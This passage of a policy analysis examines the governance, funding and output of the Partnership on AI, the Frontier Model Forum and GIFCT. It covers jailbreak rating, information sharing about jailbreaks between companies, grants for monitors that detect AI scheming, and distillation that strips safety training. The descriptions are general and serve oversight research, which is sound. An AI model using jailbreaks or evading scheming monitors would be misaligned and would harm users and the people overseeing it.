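For most of the Partnership's history, its chair came from a founding company. Apple's Jerremy Holland took over in October 2023 from Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, the first chair (Partnership on AI, 2023). In March 2026 the Partnership gave the post to Jatin Aythora, the BBC's director of research and development. One of the two new vice-chairs works for the bank Capital One, and the other founded the AI Equity Lab.

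Because the board is evenly split between company directors and others, neither group can outvote the other. At FINRA, by contrast, the public governors could outvote the industry if they all voted together. Directors from outside the companies aren't necessarily critics of them, either. A professor, a broadcaster and a civil liberties lawyer may want quite different things, while the companies share at least their commercial interests.

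The board also has narrow powers. It approves the overall strategy and decides who may join, but directors do not decide the conclusions of individual projects. This rule protects the staff from a founding company that wants to suppress an unwelcome finding, and it also prevents the ACLU's director, for example, from using a board seat to insist on a ban. Civil society has half the votes, but the board cannot tell member companies what to do with their products.

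### The synthetic media framework

The Partnership's framework on synthetic media (images, sound and video that AI has made or altered) came closer to imposing a duty. It sets out responsible practices for the firms that build the tools, the people who make content with them and the platforms that distribute it. Each organisation that signed up as a supporter had to provide a case study of how it applied the framework.

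In 2024 the Partnership published 16 of these. The contributors included AI developers such as OpenAI and Adobe, platforms such as TikTok and Meta, the dating app Bumble, the BBC, and WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video. The first set covered transparency, consent and the difference between harmful and responsible uses. The second covered direct disclosure, meaning labels or other signals showing viewers that AI made or changed the content. The Partnership used the second set to write policy recommendations.

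A final round in 2025 added case studies from Google and two civil society groups, Meedan and Code for Africa. The Partnership then published an analysis of the cases from 18 supporting organisations.

It is often hard to tell how much influence each member had on the Partnership's publications. VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* (2020) reported that staff wrote the policy papers and that the Partnership rarely revealed which members had contributed. Readers therefore could not tell whether a weak recommendation was the staff's own judgement or a concession to a company.

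The case studies resemble the yearly self-assessments in Responsible Care, because each supporter describes its own conduct. But outsiders can read the case studies, so a campaign group could compare Meta's account of its labels with what appears on Meta's platforms. Neither annual report, however, mentions an independent check on the case studies or any consequence for a supporter that ignored the framework.

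Case studies can explain why a company chose a certain label and what went wrong when it tried to apply it, but even honest ones can't show whether the framework worked. That would require knowing what share of synthetic images carried a label before and after the company signed up, ideally alongside the same figures for companies that never did. King and Lenox had comparable figures for chemical plants.

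### Tracking the developers of foundation models

The Partnership has since begun to look at companies' practices across the industry. In 2023 it published guidance on safely deploying foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many uses. In 2025 it published a method for tracking progress. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) describes the report that followed, which covered 13 developers.

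The report found that several leading organisations were working out what information to share and how, while the rest were slow to share any. Public information about the models' effects was patchy. More was known than ever about how people used them and how they might affect jobs, but nobody outside the companies knew how common harms and serious incidents were.

Six of the 13 developers do not appear on the Partnership's 2025 list of partners: Alibaba, Anthropic, Cohere, DeepSeek, Mistral and Stability AI. A review of this kind can therefore cover companies that a membership rule would not apply to. It also exposes the free riders of the earlier example to its readers. But the reviewers depend on what the companies choose to disclose, and membership gives the Partnership no right to inspect internal data.

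### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database, which began at the Partnership, is meant to fill part of this gap from outside the companies. It collects public reports of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Airlines have long used similar records of accidents and near misses to learn from one another's mistakes.

A database built on public reports can show that a type of failure has happened, and often how, but not how frequently. Suppose two companies each have ten serious failures in a year. The first runs a popular chatbot, and users or journalists report eight of them. The second sells a system that works inside other firms' offices, and only one of its failures reaches the press. The database would list eight incidents for the first company and one for the second, even though each had ten.

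The failures that matter most for frontier models may be the least visible. If a model behaves dangerously in a test before release, only the developer's staff may know. A company that voluntarily reports such a case raises its own incident count, while a more secretive rival looks safer. This is free riding again, and civil society seats on a board do not change the incentive, though a legal duty to report would.

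### Why Access Now resigned

Access Now, an international digital rights group that had wanted more from the Partnership, left in October 2020, about a year after joining. When it announced that it was joining, it said it looked forward to helping create and enforce ways of holding companies accountable, and warned that ethical principles could only be a first step towards binding safeguards.

Access Now said in its resignation letter that it was leaving because it had found "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" in the Partnership, and had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitude or get them to consult civil society systematically. It also said the members' views differed so radically that their joint work was of little use to a group with firm positions of its own.

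Facial recognition was the clearest example. Access Now wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance. The Partnership had published an educational guide to facial recognition but took no position on whether anyone should use the technology. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the Partnership's founders, were among its best-known sellers, while the ACLU and other members supported bans.

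Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, replied through VentureBeat that changing an industry takes time, that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years, and that consensus among such different members could not be rushed. Lyons cited small changes that companies had already made, and Facebook and Microsoft's participation in a contest to detect deepfakes (realistic fake videos or recordings of people). Lyons also said that work on fairness had influenced how some companies handled the subject internally, but declined to name them.

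On facial recognition, Lyons said that the Partnership decided case by case where it could have the most effect, and that it would not always be the right body to take a stance. It had previously taken a stance against using algorithms to assess defendants before trial. The conflict among its members may have made it harder to do the same on facial recognition, although Lyons did not give this as the reason.

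Lyons had a fair point about time, and the 2024 case studies were a more concrete result than anything the Partnership could cite in 2020. But outsiders could not verify most of the influence Lyons described. Amazon and Microsoft temporarily stopped selling facial recognition to US police in June 2020, during the largest protests in the country's history. The timing suggests that public pressure moved them more than discussion inside the Partnership did.

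Access Now's complaint also shows a problem with adding seats for campaign groups to counter company control. A body that needs agreement between the sellers of a technology and people who want to ban it will tend to publish explanations and general advice, because both can accept those. More seats for campaign groups would have changed the balance of the discussion but would not have given Amazon a reason to stop selling the technology.

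### Membership and work since 2025

The Partnership kept growing after Access Now left, and had 128 partners in 2024. Its *Annual Report 2025* lists 13 new partners, and it announced five more in April 2026, including the law firm DLA Piper and MLCommons, the consortium behind AILuminate. The newer partners also include a government body, the Korea AI Safety Institute.

Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch were members in 2020 but are not on the 2025 list. Their absence doesn't prove that they left in protest, and the ACLU and the AI Now Institute, a frequent critic of the industry, are still members. Among frontier developers, Google, Meta and OpenAI are partners, while Anthropic and xAI are not.

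In 2025 the Partnership published three reports on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It also published work on how AI affects workers and what information companies should disclose. The Partnership set up a European committee and a standing council of researchers to advise on its work and keep it independent. The council brings in expertise from outside the companies but has no authority over what they do.

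US agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, cited the Partnership's guidance in 2024, and the Partnership reports that it helped shape the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Advising governments may be its most promising route to influence, since a government can turn advice into a rule. The Schwartz Reisman Institute, which warned about industry principles taking this route, is a partner. The Partnership's mixed membership makes its principles less one-sided than an industry code, although the public did not elect the people who write them.

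### What a member can lose

A company becomes a partner by applying, getting the board's approval and then making a yearly contribution. The governance page describes no duty to follow the Partnership's guidance, no inspections and no penalties. The board controls entry, so it could perhaps also expel a partner, but expulsion would do little harm to a large developer. It could still sell its models and read the guidance, which is free to everyone.

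The only sanction campaign groups have is to leave. Companies gain credibility from working with their critics and lose some of it when a critic publicly resigns, as Access Now did in 2020. All six founding companies were still partners in 2025, along with more than a hundred other organisations, so the loss of one critic did not make membership worthless to the companies. A joint departure by most of the campaign groups would be a more serious threat, but the groups would lose their access to the companies.

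## The Frontier Model Forum: its governance, money and output

The Frontier Model Forum admits only companies, so it has never had to reconcile the sellers of a technology with people who want to ban it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Those six were still its only members in June 2026, according to *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the executive director's statement to Congress. These large US developers control the Forum completely, so its record shows what they do with such a body.

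### Founding and membership

The founders promised in their joint launch statement (OpenAI, *Frontier Model Forum*, 2023) to support safety research, identify good practices and share knowledge with governments and others. They also wanted to help apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer, but the Forum no longer lists this among its purposes. It concentrates on severe dangers to the public, mainly advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

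The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business associations and chambers of commerce, whereas the Partnership on AI is a charity. Business associations exist to serve the common interests of their industry and may lobby for them. The Forum states on its website that it does not lobby and that its work benefits the public.

The founders first defined frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities of "the most advanced existing models". Taken literally, this definition excluded every existing model. The current definition covers any general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. For example, if the best of those older models scores 60 on a range of tests, a company whose new model scores 65 could qualify, even if the best model on the market scores 80. The Forum chose a loose definition so that companies slightly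 behind the leaders could join.

A company that wants to join the Frontier Model Forum must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It also needs a record on safety. To meet this requirement in 2024, according to the Forum's *Membership* page, a company had to acknowledge the risks publicly, publish guidelines for assessing and reducing them, and support outside research, including third-party evaluations. It had to prove that it reviewed the safety of its models throughout their life and that a review could delay or suspend a release. It also had to help pay for the Forum's work for at least three years.

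The condition about delays is the most demanding because delays cost money, but a company could meet it with a written process, even if that process has never led to a delay.

These tests don't explain every absence. xAI builds frontier models and has published a safety framework, but it is not a member. Neither is DeepSeek or any other Chinese developer. These companies may never have applied.

### A board of company employees

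Each member firm appoints one director to the Frontier Model Forum, according to the Forum's first tax filing, which the website Siviq republishes. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists six directors, all employees of the member firms and none with a title in safety research. Four work in policy or public affairs: Anthropic's head of global affairs, Google DeepMind's head of frontier policy, Meta's director of AI policy and governance, and OpenAI's head of national security policy. The other two are Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer and a director at Amazon Web Services.

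Policy staff are a natural choice for a body that writes guidance and talks to governments. They are less well placed to judge whether a particular safety test works, but the Forum's working groups bring in specialists for that. A board seat also took little time at first. The tax filing for July 2023 to June 2024 lists one hour of work a week for each company director.

The same filing counts four of the board's five voting members as independent. In US tax filings, "independent" mainly means that the organisation itself does not pay the director, not that the director is independent of the companies the organisation represents.

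### The advisory board that never appeared

At the launch, the founders promised to set up an advisory board "over the coming months", representing a range of backgrounds and perspectives, to help guide the Forum's strategy. The Forum repeated the promise on its website. When it named Meserole as its first director in October 2023, it again said the board would follow in the coming months, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, OpenAI-backed AI safety forum names first director, plans advisory board* (2023).

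In 2024 the Frontier Model Forum's website still described a future "global advisory board" that would include leaders from academia and civil society. By 2026 the Forum had removed that sentence and left the text around it almost unchanged. Its annual report does not mention an advisory board. Its list of publications and news from 2023 to July 2026 contains no announcement of the board's members or of the plan's end.

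This may simply be because the Forum had only one employee besides its director in spring 2024 and has since consulted outside specialists through its working groups, for instance on biosafety. But the Forum chooses those specialists for particular topics, while the advisory board was meant to help set priorities.

The advisory board would have had no vote, but it would have given outsiders a regular way to ask why the Forum was working on one danger and not another. The Forum acknowledges in its technical report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that deciding how much risk is acceptable requires public debate and input from diverse groups. The board could have supplied some of that input.

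### Money

Member firms fund the Forum through fees. Its operating revenue was $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025. Over the same period, programmes' share of spending rose from 55% to 61%, administration's fell from 42% to 35%, and development's rose from 3% to 4%. The annual report does not give total spending, so the dollar amounts cannot be calculated from these shares.

According to the tax filing, the Forum received $2.0 million in membership dues in its first twelve months and spent only $1.03 million, partly because its director started in October 2023 and its first other employee in March 2024. Staff cost about $402,000, legal fees $202,000, advertising $165,000 and travel $74,000. Legal fees and advertising together made up more than a third of spending. The Forum made no grants from its own budget that year. It had no independent audit of its accounts and was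 still developing its governing documents.

The Forum does not publish its fee, but its income of $2 million from four founders, and later $3 million from six members, would fit a flat fee of $500,000 each. The first year's accounts also show that the Forum was still owed exactly $500,000 at the end of June 2024. If this inference is right, the departure of one company would cost the Forum a sixth of its income and save the company a trivial sum.

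The Forum is small even by the standards of voluntary bodies. Its revenue in fiscal 2025 was $3 million, a third of the Partnership on AI's income in 2024. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs $1 million a year, so the Forum's entire revenue would pay for three. It can organise meetings and write reports, but it could not test its members' models without borrowing their staff or raising far more money.

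### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum's largest sums have gone through the AI Safety Fund, which pays for research outside the companies. The fund began in October 2023 with commitments of more than $10 million, and the annual report lists its size as $12 million. The four founding companies contributed, along with the philanthropic donors Schmidt Sciences, the Packard and McGovern foundations, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The Forum does not say how much each gave.

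The first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients, who worked on tests for biological dangers, methods for dealing with other dangerous capabilities, and ways to detect deceptive AI behaviour. The second round gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names the second group of grantees. Apollo Research received money to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents. Morgan State University is comparing how people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools, and the University of Toronto is studying how sanctions might regulate groups of AI agents.

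The two rounds total about $9.2 million. The Forum says it has allocated more than $10 million, and the difference may be direct grants, which the annual report mentions without giving amounts. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent research bottlenecks.

An outside body, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first. In *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* (April 2024), the Forum called Meridian's grant-making arm the fund's "independent administrator". In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over. The Forum had invited proposals for the second round in late 2024 but did not award the grants until November 2025, about a year later. The change of manager may have caused some of the delay.

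The closure removed a safeguard, though the Forum did not cause it. An outside manager could reject a project that the companies liked, or pay for research that might embarrass them, without answering to their policy staff. Now the fund's manager answers to a board of company employees. The Forum describes the selection as rigorous but does not name the reviewers. The list of grantees shows no obvious favouritism, and research on scheming could well produce results unwelcome to developers. Appointing a new outside manager or naming the reviewers would make such reassurance less necessary.

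### The Virology Capabilities Test

One result of the fund is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the nonprofit SecureBio developed to find out whether AI models could help someone do dangerous work with viruses. Scientific papers mostly describe experiments that succeeded. Someone repeating one may get stuck on a detail the paper leaves out, and an experienced colleague can often spot the problem from a photograph. A model with the same skill would help both honest researchers and anyone trying to produce a dangerous virus.

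The test's questions therefore ask for help with laboratory work that has gone wrong. The annual report describes 322 questions, with original photographs and microscope images, about methods that have both peaceful and harmful uses. SecureBio makes the questions available to company safety teams, regulators and academic researchers.

Developers were still using the test in late 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts the total at 279 questions, without explaining why this is lower than the Forum's figure. It leaves out the 172 questions that need images and reports results on the other 107. Human experts scored 21.1% on those 107, and Beam was among the highest-scoring models.

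The experts' low score shows how specialised the questions are. A model that scores much higher could give advice that many trained virologists could not. But the questions exclude explicitly hazardous material, and the report stresses that the test measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack. An attacker with good advice would still need equipment, materials and practical skill.

The test is stronger evidence of the Forum's value than most of its own publications, because other people can use it to measure something. The fund also paid the company Nemesys Insights to write roughly 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. When the annual report appeared, the data were awaiting a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous.

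### What the briefs and reports recommend

By the end of July 2026 the Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page. Many concern the companies' safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the usual parts of a framework, which work in order:

1. The company identifies the main dangers, such as help with a serious cyberattack.
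2. It sets a threshold for each, meaning a level of ability at which the model needs closer scrutiny or stronger safeguards.
3. It tests whether the model has reached the threshold.
4. If the model has reached it and could enable serious harm, the company adds safeguards.

Other briefs deal with narrower questions. A March 2025 brief on biological tests sorts results into those to make public, those to share only with trusted experts and those a company should keep to itself. The Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) draws on discussions between member firms and biosafety specialists to suggest when a model needs extra checks. A June 2026 brief on AI agents separates the security of the model from that of the software around it, the environment where it runs and the tools it can use. Meserole told Congress that strong controls on the environment and the tools can limit the damage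 when the less predictable parts fail.

This is useful advice, especially for a developer writing its first framework. But the Forum does not require members to follow it. The Forum presents it as guidance, often as a description of "current approaches", and several titles include the word "preliminary".

### Whether anyone has adopted them

Every member firm has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The Forum claims a key role in pioneering such frameworks, but its cyber report traces their main parts to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, pledges that companies made to governments in 2024. xAI, which is not a member, also has a framework. The Future of Life Institute observed in 2026 that companies were publishing fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the US and the EU approached. The Forum may have improved the details, but companies had strong reasons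 to write frameworks anyway.

The institute also found that the frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the final decision. The Forum had published technical reports on thresholds and third-party assessment about a year earlier, so its advice had not been enough to fix these weaknesses.

California now requires large developers to publish a framework, which is in line with the Forum's advice. It is hard to credit this to the Forum, because legislators could also draw on the companies' pledges and early frameworks. Technical standards offer the Forum a more direct route to influence. In May 2026, the standards committee INCITS listed a draft US technical standard for managing the risks of frontier AI. Meserole cited the draft to Congress and said the Forum was contributing to standards efforts. Such a standard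 would be voluntary unless a contract or a law required it.

The Forum's most precise publication so far may be a scale for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The Forum released version 1.0 in November 2026. Its *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that without a common scale, two companies may rate the same jailbreak differently, and engineers may fix a minor problem before a serious one.

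The scale gives each jailbreak from 0 to 3 points on four questions:

- How much does it add to what an attacker could already do?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How easy is it to use?
- How easy is it to discover?

The first two scores measure severity and the last two likelihood, and together they produce a rating from low to critical. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* gives the example of a jailbreak that helps flood a website with traffic. Attackers can already buy that service on the black market, so the jailbreak would normally score 0 on the first question. The first score limits how far the others can move the final rating. As ordinary models and hacking tools improve, the same jailbreak may deserve a lower score in 2028 than in 2026.

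The Forum is testing whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and it invited public comments until 21 December 2026. It advised against relying on version 1.0 of the scale in the meantime. Representatives of five member firms praised the scale in the announcement. Nobody from Meta did, though this may not be significant. The scale can help an engineer decide what to fix first, but it cannot make a company act, because the announcement sets no deadline for fixing a critical jailbreak.

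### Criticism

In *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be*, published on the day of the launch, Confino (2023) raised the possibility that the Forum would gain undue influence over AI policy. Mark Fagan, who teaches public policy at Harvard, told Confino that any attempt by an organisation to influence policy can count as lobbying. Fagan expected lawmakers to treat the Forum cautiously but use its expertise, because outsiders would always know less about the models. Fagan thought policymakers, not the Forum, were responsible for preventing undue influence.

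By the usual legal measure, the Forum seems to have kept its promise not to lobby, at least in its first year. It reported spending no more than $2,000 on lobbying in its tax filing. But it does lobby by Fagan's broader measure, since it sent five sets of comments to US government bodies between September 2024 and March 2026, including one on the federal AI Action Plan.

Meserole's testimony shows that the line between stating general priorities and advocating specific policies can be thin. Meserole promised not to advocate specific policy measures, then urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information about AI threats instead of creating new ones. Meserole also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. These are general priorities and may well be sensible, but the Forum runs one of the existing channels, so it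 has an interest in the advice. Its members can also lobby separately, whatever the Forum's policy.

Soon after the launch, ITPro's *Big Tech AI alliance has ‘almost zero’ chance of achieving goals* quoted an analyst at the research firm Gartner who predicted that the Forum would fail for a different reason. The analyst thought fierce competitors had practically no chance of agreeing on a useful solution for both closed and open models and getting everyone to adopt it. This was too pessimistic about agreement, since the members have signed an information-sharing agreement and produced a common scale for jailbreaks. The prediction about adoption has held up better, since the Forum's guidance is not binding and several important developers are still not members.

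*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on AI governance, criticises company self-regulation more broadly. It argues that AI developers' voluntary commitments depend on the companies' own reports, and that no outside body can demand a justification or impose consequences. Its example is Anthropic's May 2025 revision of its safety framework, which outside observers thought weakened several commitments.

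### The Forum's case for itself

Meserole defends the Forum by arguing that it built useful things before the need for them was obvious. In the June 2026 testimony, Meserole listed the information-sharing agreement, the research funding and new practices for managing risk. Models with advanced hacking skills had arrived by then, and Meserole argued that they made trusted channels between companies, governments and the public more important.

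Meserole also argued that nobody should have been surprised by these skills. In early 2025, researchers predicted that scores on a software engineering test would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year. The leading models reached around 80% at the start of 2026, and Anthropic's Mythos then scored 93%. Progress in finding software flaws had followed a similar path for nearly two years.

The evidence for the trend is good, but it makes the Forum's record look weaker. One of its three mandates is to share information about frontier AI with governments, academia and civil society, but Meserole conceded that policymakers' awareness of the trend had been relatively low. If the companies could see these abilities coming, the Forum did not get the message across. It may have lacked the staff to do so, and policymakers may not have listened.

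### What membership requires in practice

The companies fund the Forum and hold all the votes, so its structure is closer to Responsible Care in the 1990s than to FINRA or the Partnership on AI. Unlike Responsible Care, it has no code that members must report on each year. Its closest equivalent is its entry tests, and the membership page does not describe any later check that a company still meets them.

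The page also gives the Forum no right to inspect a member's models, test results or internal records. Applicants supply evidence about their own safety processes, and members share warnings with one another under their separate agreement. Outsiders can read the Forum's free general advice and much of the research it funds. Its list of publications contains no assessment of an individual member, so customers and legislators cannot use it to judge which members are careful.

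The membership page also describes no fines, suspension or expulsion. Anthropic's experience suggests that a company can weaken its framework and remain a member. It was still a member in June 2026, a year after the revision that critics objected to. The revision may not have broken any entry requirement, since members need only have safety guidelines and a review process, and can decide how strict to make them.

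Expulsion would take away a company's vote and probably its access to the shared warnings, which could matter to its security staff, but the company could still sell models. The Forum could make more use of its existing tests by asking each member to show every year that its safety reviews can delay a release, and by publishing which members had done so. This would need no new law, but the six companies on the board would have to vote for it.

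## Sharing threat information between rival companies

Members of the Frontier Model Forum warn one another about dangers specific to frontier AI under a voluntary agreement that all of them signed in March 2025. The Forum spent about a year with the companies' experts and lawyers settling what rivals could tell one another, according to its announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Meanwhile, it practised by sharing findings that members were publishing anyway. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, for example, the Forum notified researchers at the other companies.

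### What members may share

The agreement has three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that let someone defeat a model's safeguards or corrupt the model. A company might discover that a certain kind of role-play gets its model to answer questions it should refuse.
- Threats are attempts to gain access to a frontier model, or to manipulate it, without permission. A company might pass on the internet addresses of a group that is trying to break into its systems.
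- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale. A company's tests might show that a new model can find and exploit software flaws without human help.

Capabilities of concern are probably the most awkward category for competitors to share. If a company describes what an unreleased model can do, its rivals learn that it is possible and can't disregard this when they plan their own research.

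### From discovery to a rival's defence

The Forum has published enough about its information-sharing process to trace a hypothetical report through most of it. Suppose a tester at Company A finds a jailbreak that gets the company's model to help with dangerous biology.

1. Company A checks that the finding fits a category. This jailbreak does, but an ordinary fault, such as a chatbot that invents a quotation, does not.
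2. It decides whether to tell the others. The Forum describes no duty to share and no deadline.
3. It sends the report through the Forum's confidential channel, perhaps with examples of the prompts that worked. The channel's rules protect trade secrets and are meant to keep the exchange within competition law.
4. Company B receives the report and tries the jailbreak on its own model.
5. If the jailbreak works there too, Company B can add examples to its safety training, improve its filters or build a new test.

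The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses for shared information, all tied to safety or security, such as detecting threats, planning for incidents and doing safety research. A company could not use a rival's report to plan a product, but the rival has no obvious way to find out if it did.

The Forum also mentions no duty on Company B to fix the flaw or to tell Company A how it responded. The jailbreak scale the Forum released in November 2026 could help Company B judge how urgent the problem is, but Company B still decides what to do about it.

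### Sharing, reporting and responding

Information sharing is easy to confuse with two other activities, incident reporting and incident response. The table follows the Forum's definitions.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously, ideally before any harm | After a qualifying event, within a set period | As soon as the company identifies an incident |
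| Who takes part | Companies, researchers and governments | A company and the authority it reports to | The affected company and any outside help |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Official awareness and oversight | Containing the damage and recovering |

If a criminal used Company A's jailbreak in a real attack, the company's security staff would close the accounts and repair the filter, which is incident response. The same event might also require the company to notify a government authority, and the company could warn its rivals through the Forum. The Forum handles only the warning. It is not involved in mandatory incident reporting, according to its slides for a May 2026 workshop, published by the US standards agency NIST (2026).

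The Forum wants to keep information sharing between companies separate from mandatory reporting, because companies would share less if telling a rival about a flaw could trigger a legal duty to report it. It also thinks voluntary channels are better than compulsory reports for near misses and early warning signs, because too many minor reports could make the serious ones harder to spot.

This is a reasonable point about incentives, but governments then depend on the companies to tell them about near misses. Developers may brief an agency about them, and several have standing arrangements with CAISI. If a developer does not, the authorities learn of the danger only when something goes wrong badly enough to meet the legal definition of an incident.

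### What the first year produced

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* says this sharing supported the companies' efforts to make their models safer. The Forum had also used shared material to write guidance and build test data on dual-use prompts, which are questions that could serve either honest research or an attack.

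In May the Frontier Model Forum went a little further and said that shared information had led to concrete improvements at member firms. It did not describe one. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, its standing page on the subject, lists three public updates between March 2025 and May 2026. From these updates, outsiders cannot learn:

- how many reports members sent, or whether one company sent most of them
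- how the reports divide among the three categories
- how long companies waited before sharing a flaw
- how long the recipients took to fix it, and how many never did
- whether any warning turned out to be wrong
- how much harm the sharing prevented.

Prevented harm is hard to measure because an attack that never happened leaves no record. The number of reports and the response times are easier to track, since someone only has to write down dates. Readers currently cannot tell from the Forum's statements whether the channel carried five reports in a year or five hundred.

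The Forum plans to try sharing threat information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. This would matter more than improving the channel further, because a dangerous jailbreak may also work on the models of companies that never receive the warning.

### Adversarial distillation

The best-documented use of the channel is to counter copying through adversarial distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation is adversarial when a developer trains on the outputs of a rival's model in violation of the rival's terms of service.

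American developers became worried about this in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through problems step by step. Microsoft and OpenAI investigated whether DeepSeek had extracted large amounts of data from OpenAI's models to build it. In February 2026, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still doing so, with increasingly sophisticated methods. That month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of the same practice.

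In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect such copying and identify who was behind it. The story, which Hindustan Times carried as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, relies largely on unnamed sources. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. The sources also said uncertainty about competition law limited what the companies told one another.

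Copying fits the agreement's "threats" category if breaching the terms of service counts as unauthorised access. Whether companies should share information about it through a safety channel depends on why they want to stop it.

The safety argument is that distillation transfers a teacher model's skills to a student model without its safeguards. Someone who wants a good coding model collects answers to hard coding problems and has no reason to collect refusals. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a student model can keep strong coding abilities while learning little, if any, of the teacher's safety training.

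Meserole told Congress that adversarial distillation creates two dangers. A foreign government could use the copied abilities to attack the United States, and if a developer releases the copy openly, criminals can use it without safeguards. Meserole also argued that no effort to secure critical infrastructure will work unless it deals with adversarial distillation.

A ban on copying models through distillation probably would not keep unprotected models out of circulation, because people can strip safeguards from an open-weight model however its developer trained it. A ban could delay the arrival of dangerous abilities in such models. How long depends on how much Chinese developers have gained from distillation, and as of April the three American companies had published no evidence on this. They can count suspicious requests, but that count does not show how much the copier's model improved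 as a result.

The commercial argument is easier to support. Most Chinese models are open-weight and cheap to use, while OpenAI and its peers need paying customers to cover enormous spending on data centres. An unnamed source told Hindustan Times that US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in profit a year.

The definition of adversarial distillation also matches the companies' commercial interest more closely than it matches danger. A developer that copied a model would breach the terms of service even if it added excellent safeguards, while one that trained an equally dangerous model from scratch would not breach them.

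The safety concern may still be sincere, since blocking a copier's account serves both purposes. But the profit motive probably affects which warnings companies share. Warning a rival about a biological jailbreak takes time and helps a competitor, while warning it about a copier also protects the company giving the warning, because a cheap imitation of the rival's model would compete with its own product too. This suggests that members will share information about copying more eagerly than information about weapons, but the Forum has published nothing that would show whether they do.

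Sharing threat information has limits even against the copying of models. By September 2026 US companies were still warning the authorities about copying, and China was threatening countermeasures if the US tried to constrain Chinese models. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) suggests that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, but that copiers can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model. A shared list of suspicious accounts would not catch this, because the conversations come from ordinary users' accounts.

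Shared warnings can also harm innocent users. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that every common method of adversarial distillation has legitimate uses. A university researcher may ask a model to grade thousands of answers and explain each grade, as someone trying to copy the model would. If one company flags that researcher and the others act on the warning, the researcher could lose access to several leading models at once. The Forum's public summaries describe no way to appeal. Two older schemes have also dealt with this problem.

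### The counter-terrorism fingerprint database

Four technology companies founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017 to stop groups such as ISIS from exploiting their platforms. It had 33 members at the end of 2024, and Anthropic was one of seven that joined in 2025, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026).

Its main tool is a shared database of hashes. A hash is a digital fingerprint, a string of numbers that software computes from an image, video or document. When a member finds terrorist material, it computes the hash, labels it and adds it to the database. Other members compute hashes for the files on their own platforms and look for matches. They never receive the original file from the database, and reconstructing it from the hash is extremely difficult. Each company applies its own rules to any match, so removal is not automatic.

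At the end of 2024 the database held about 2.3 million hashes. GIFCT (2025) estimates that these represent about 408,000 distinct items: 330,000 images, 78,000 videos and about 200 documents. GIFCT also runs an alert system for attacks that spread online, such as a shooting that the gunman livestreams. It activated the system 14 times in 2025, twice as often as in 2024.

Hashes keep the original pictures private, which also makes mistakes hard to spot. A company that receives a hash cannot see the picture it was made from unless the same picture appears on its own platform. By then, the company that added the hash may have deleted the original, because privacy laws limit how long it can keep such material.

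Errors also arise from context, because a video that glorifies an attack when posted on one account may be evidence or news on another. About 91% of the hashes carry a label for the type of behaviour, and three-quarters of those labels are for glorifying terrorist acts. Members can record whether they agree with a hash's label, but only about 2% of hashes had any such feedback. Most of it was agreement, which is some evidence that those labels are right but doesn't show whether the others are.

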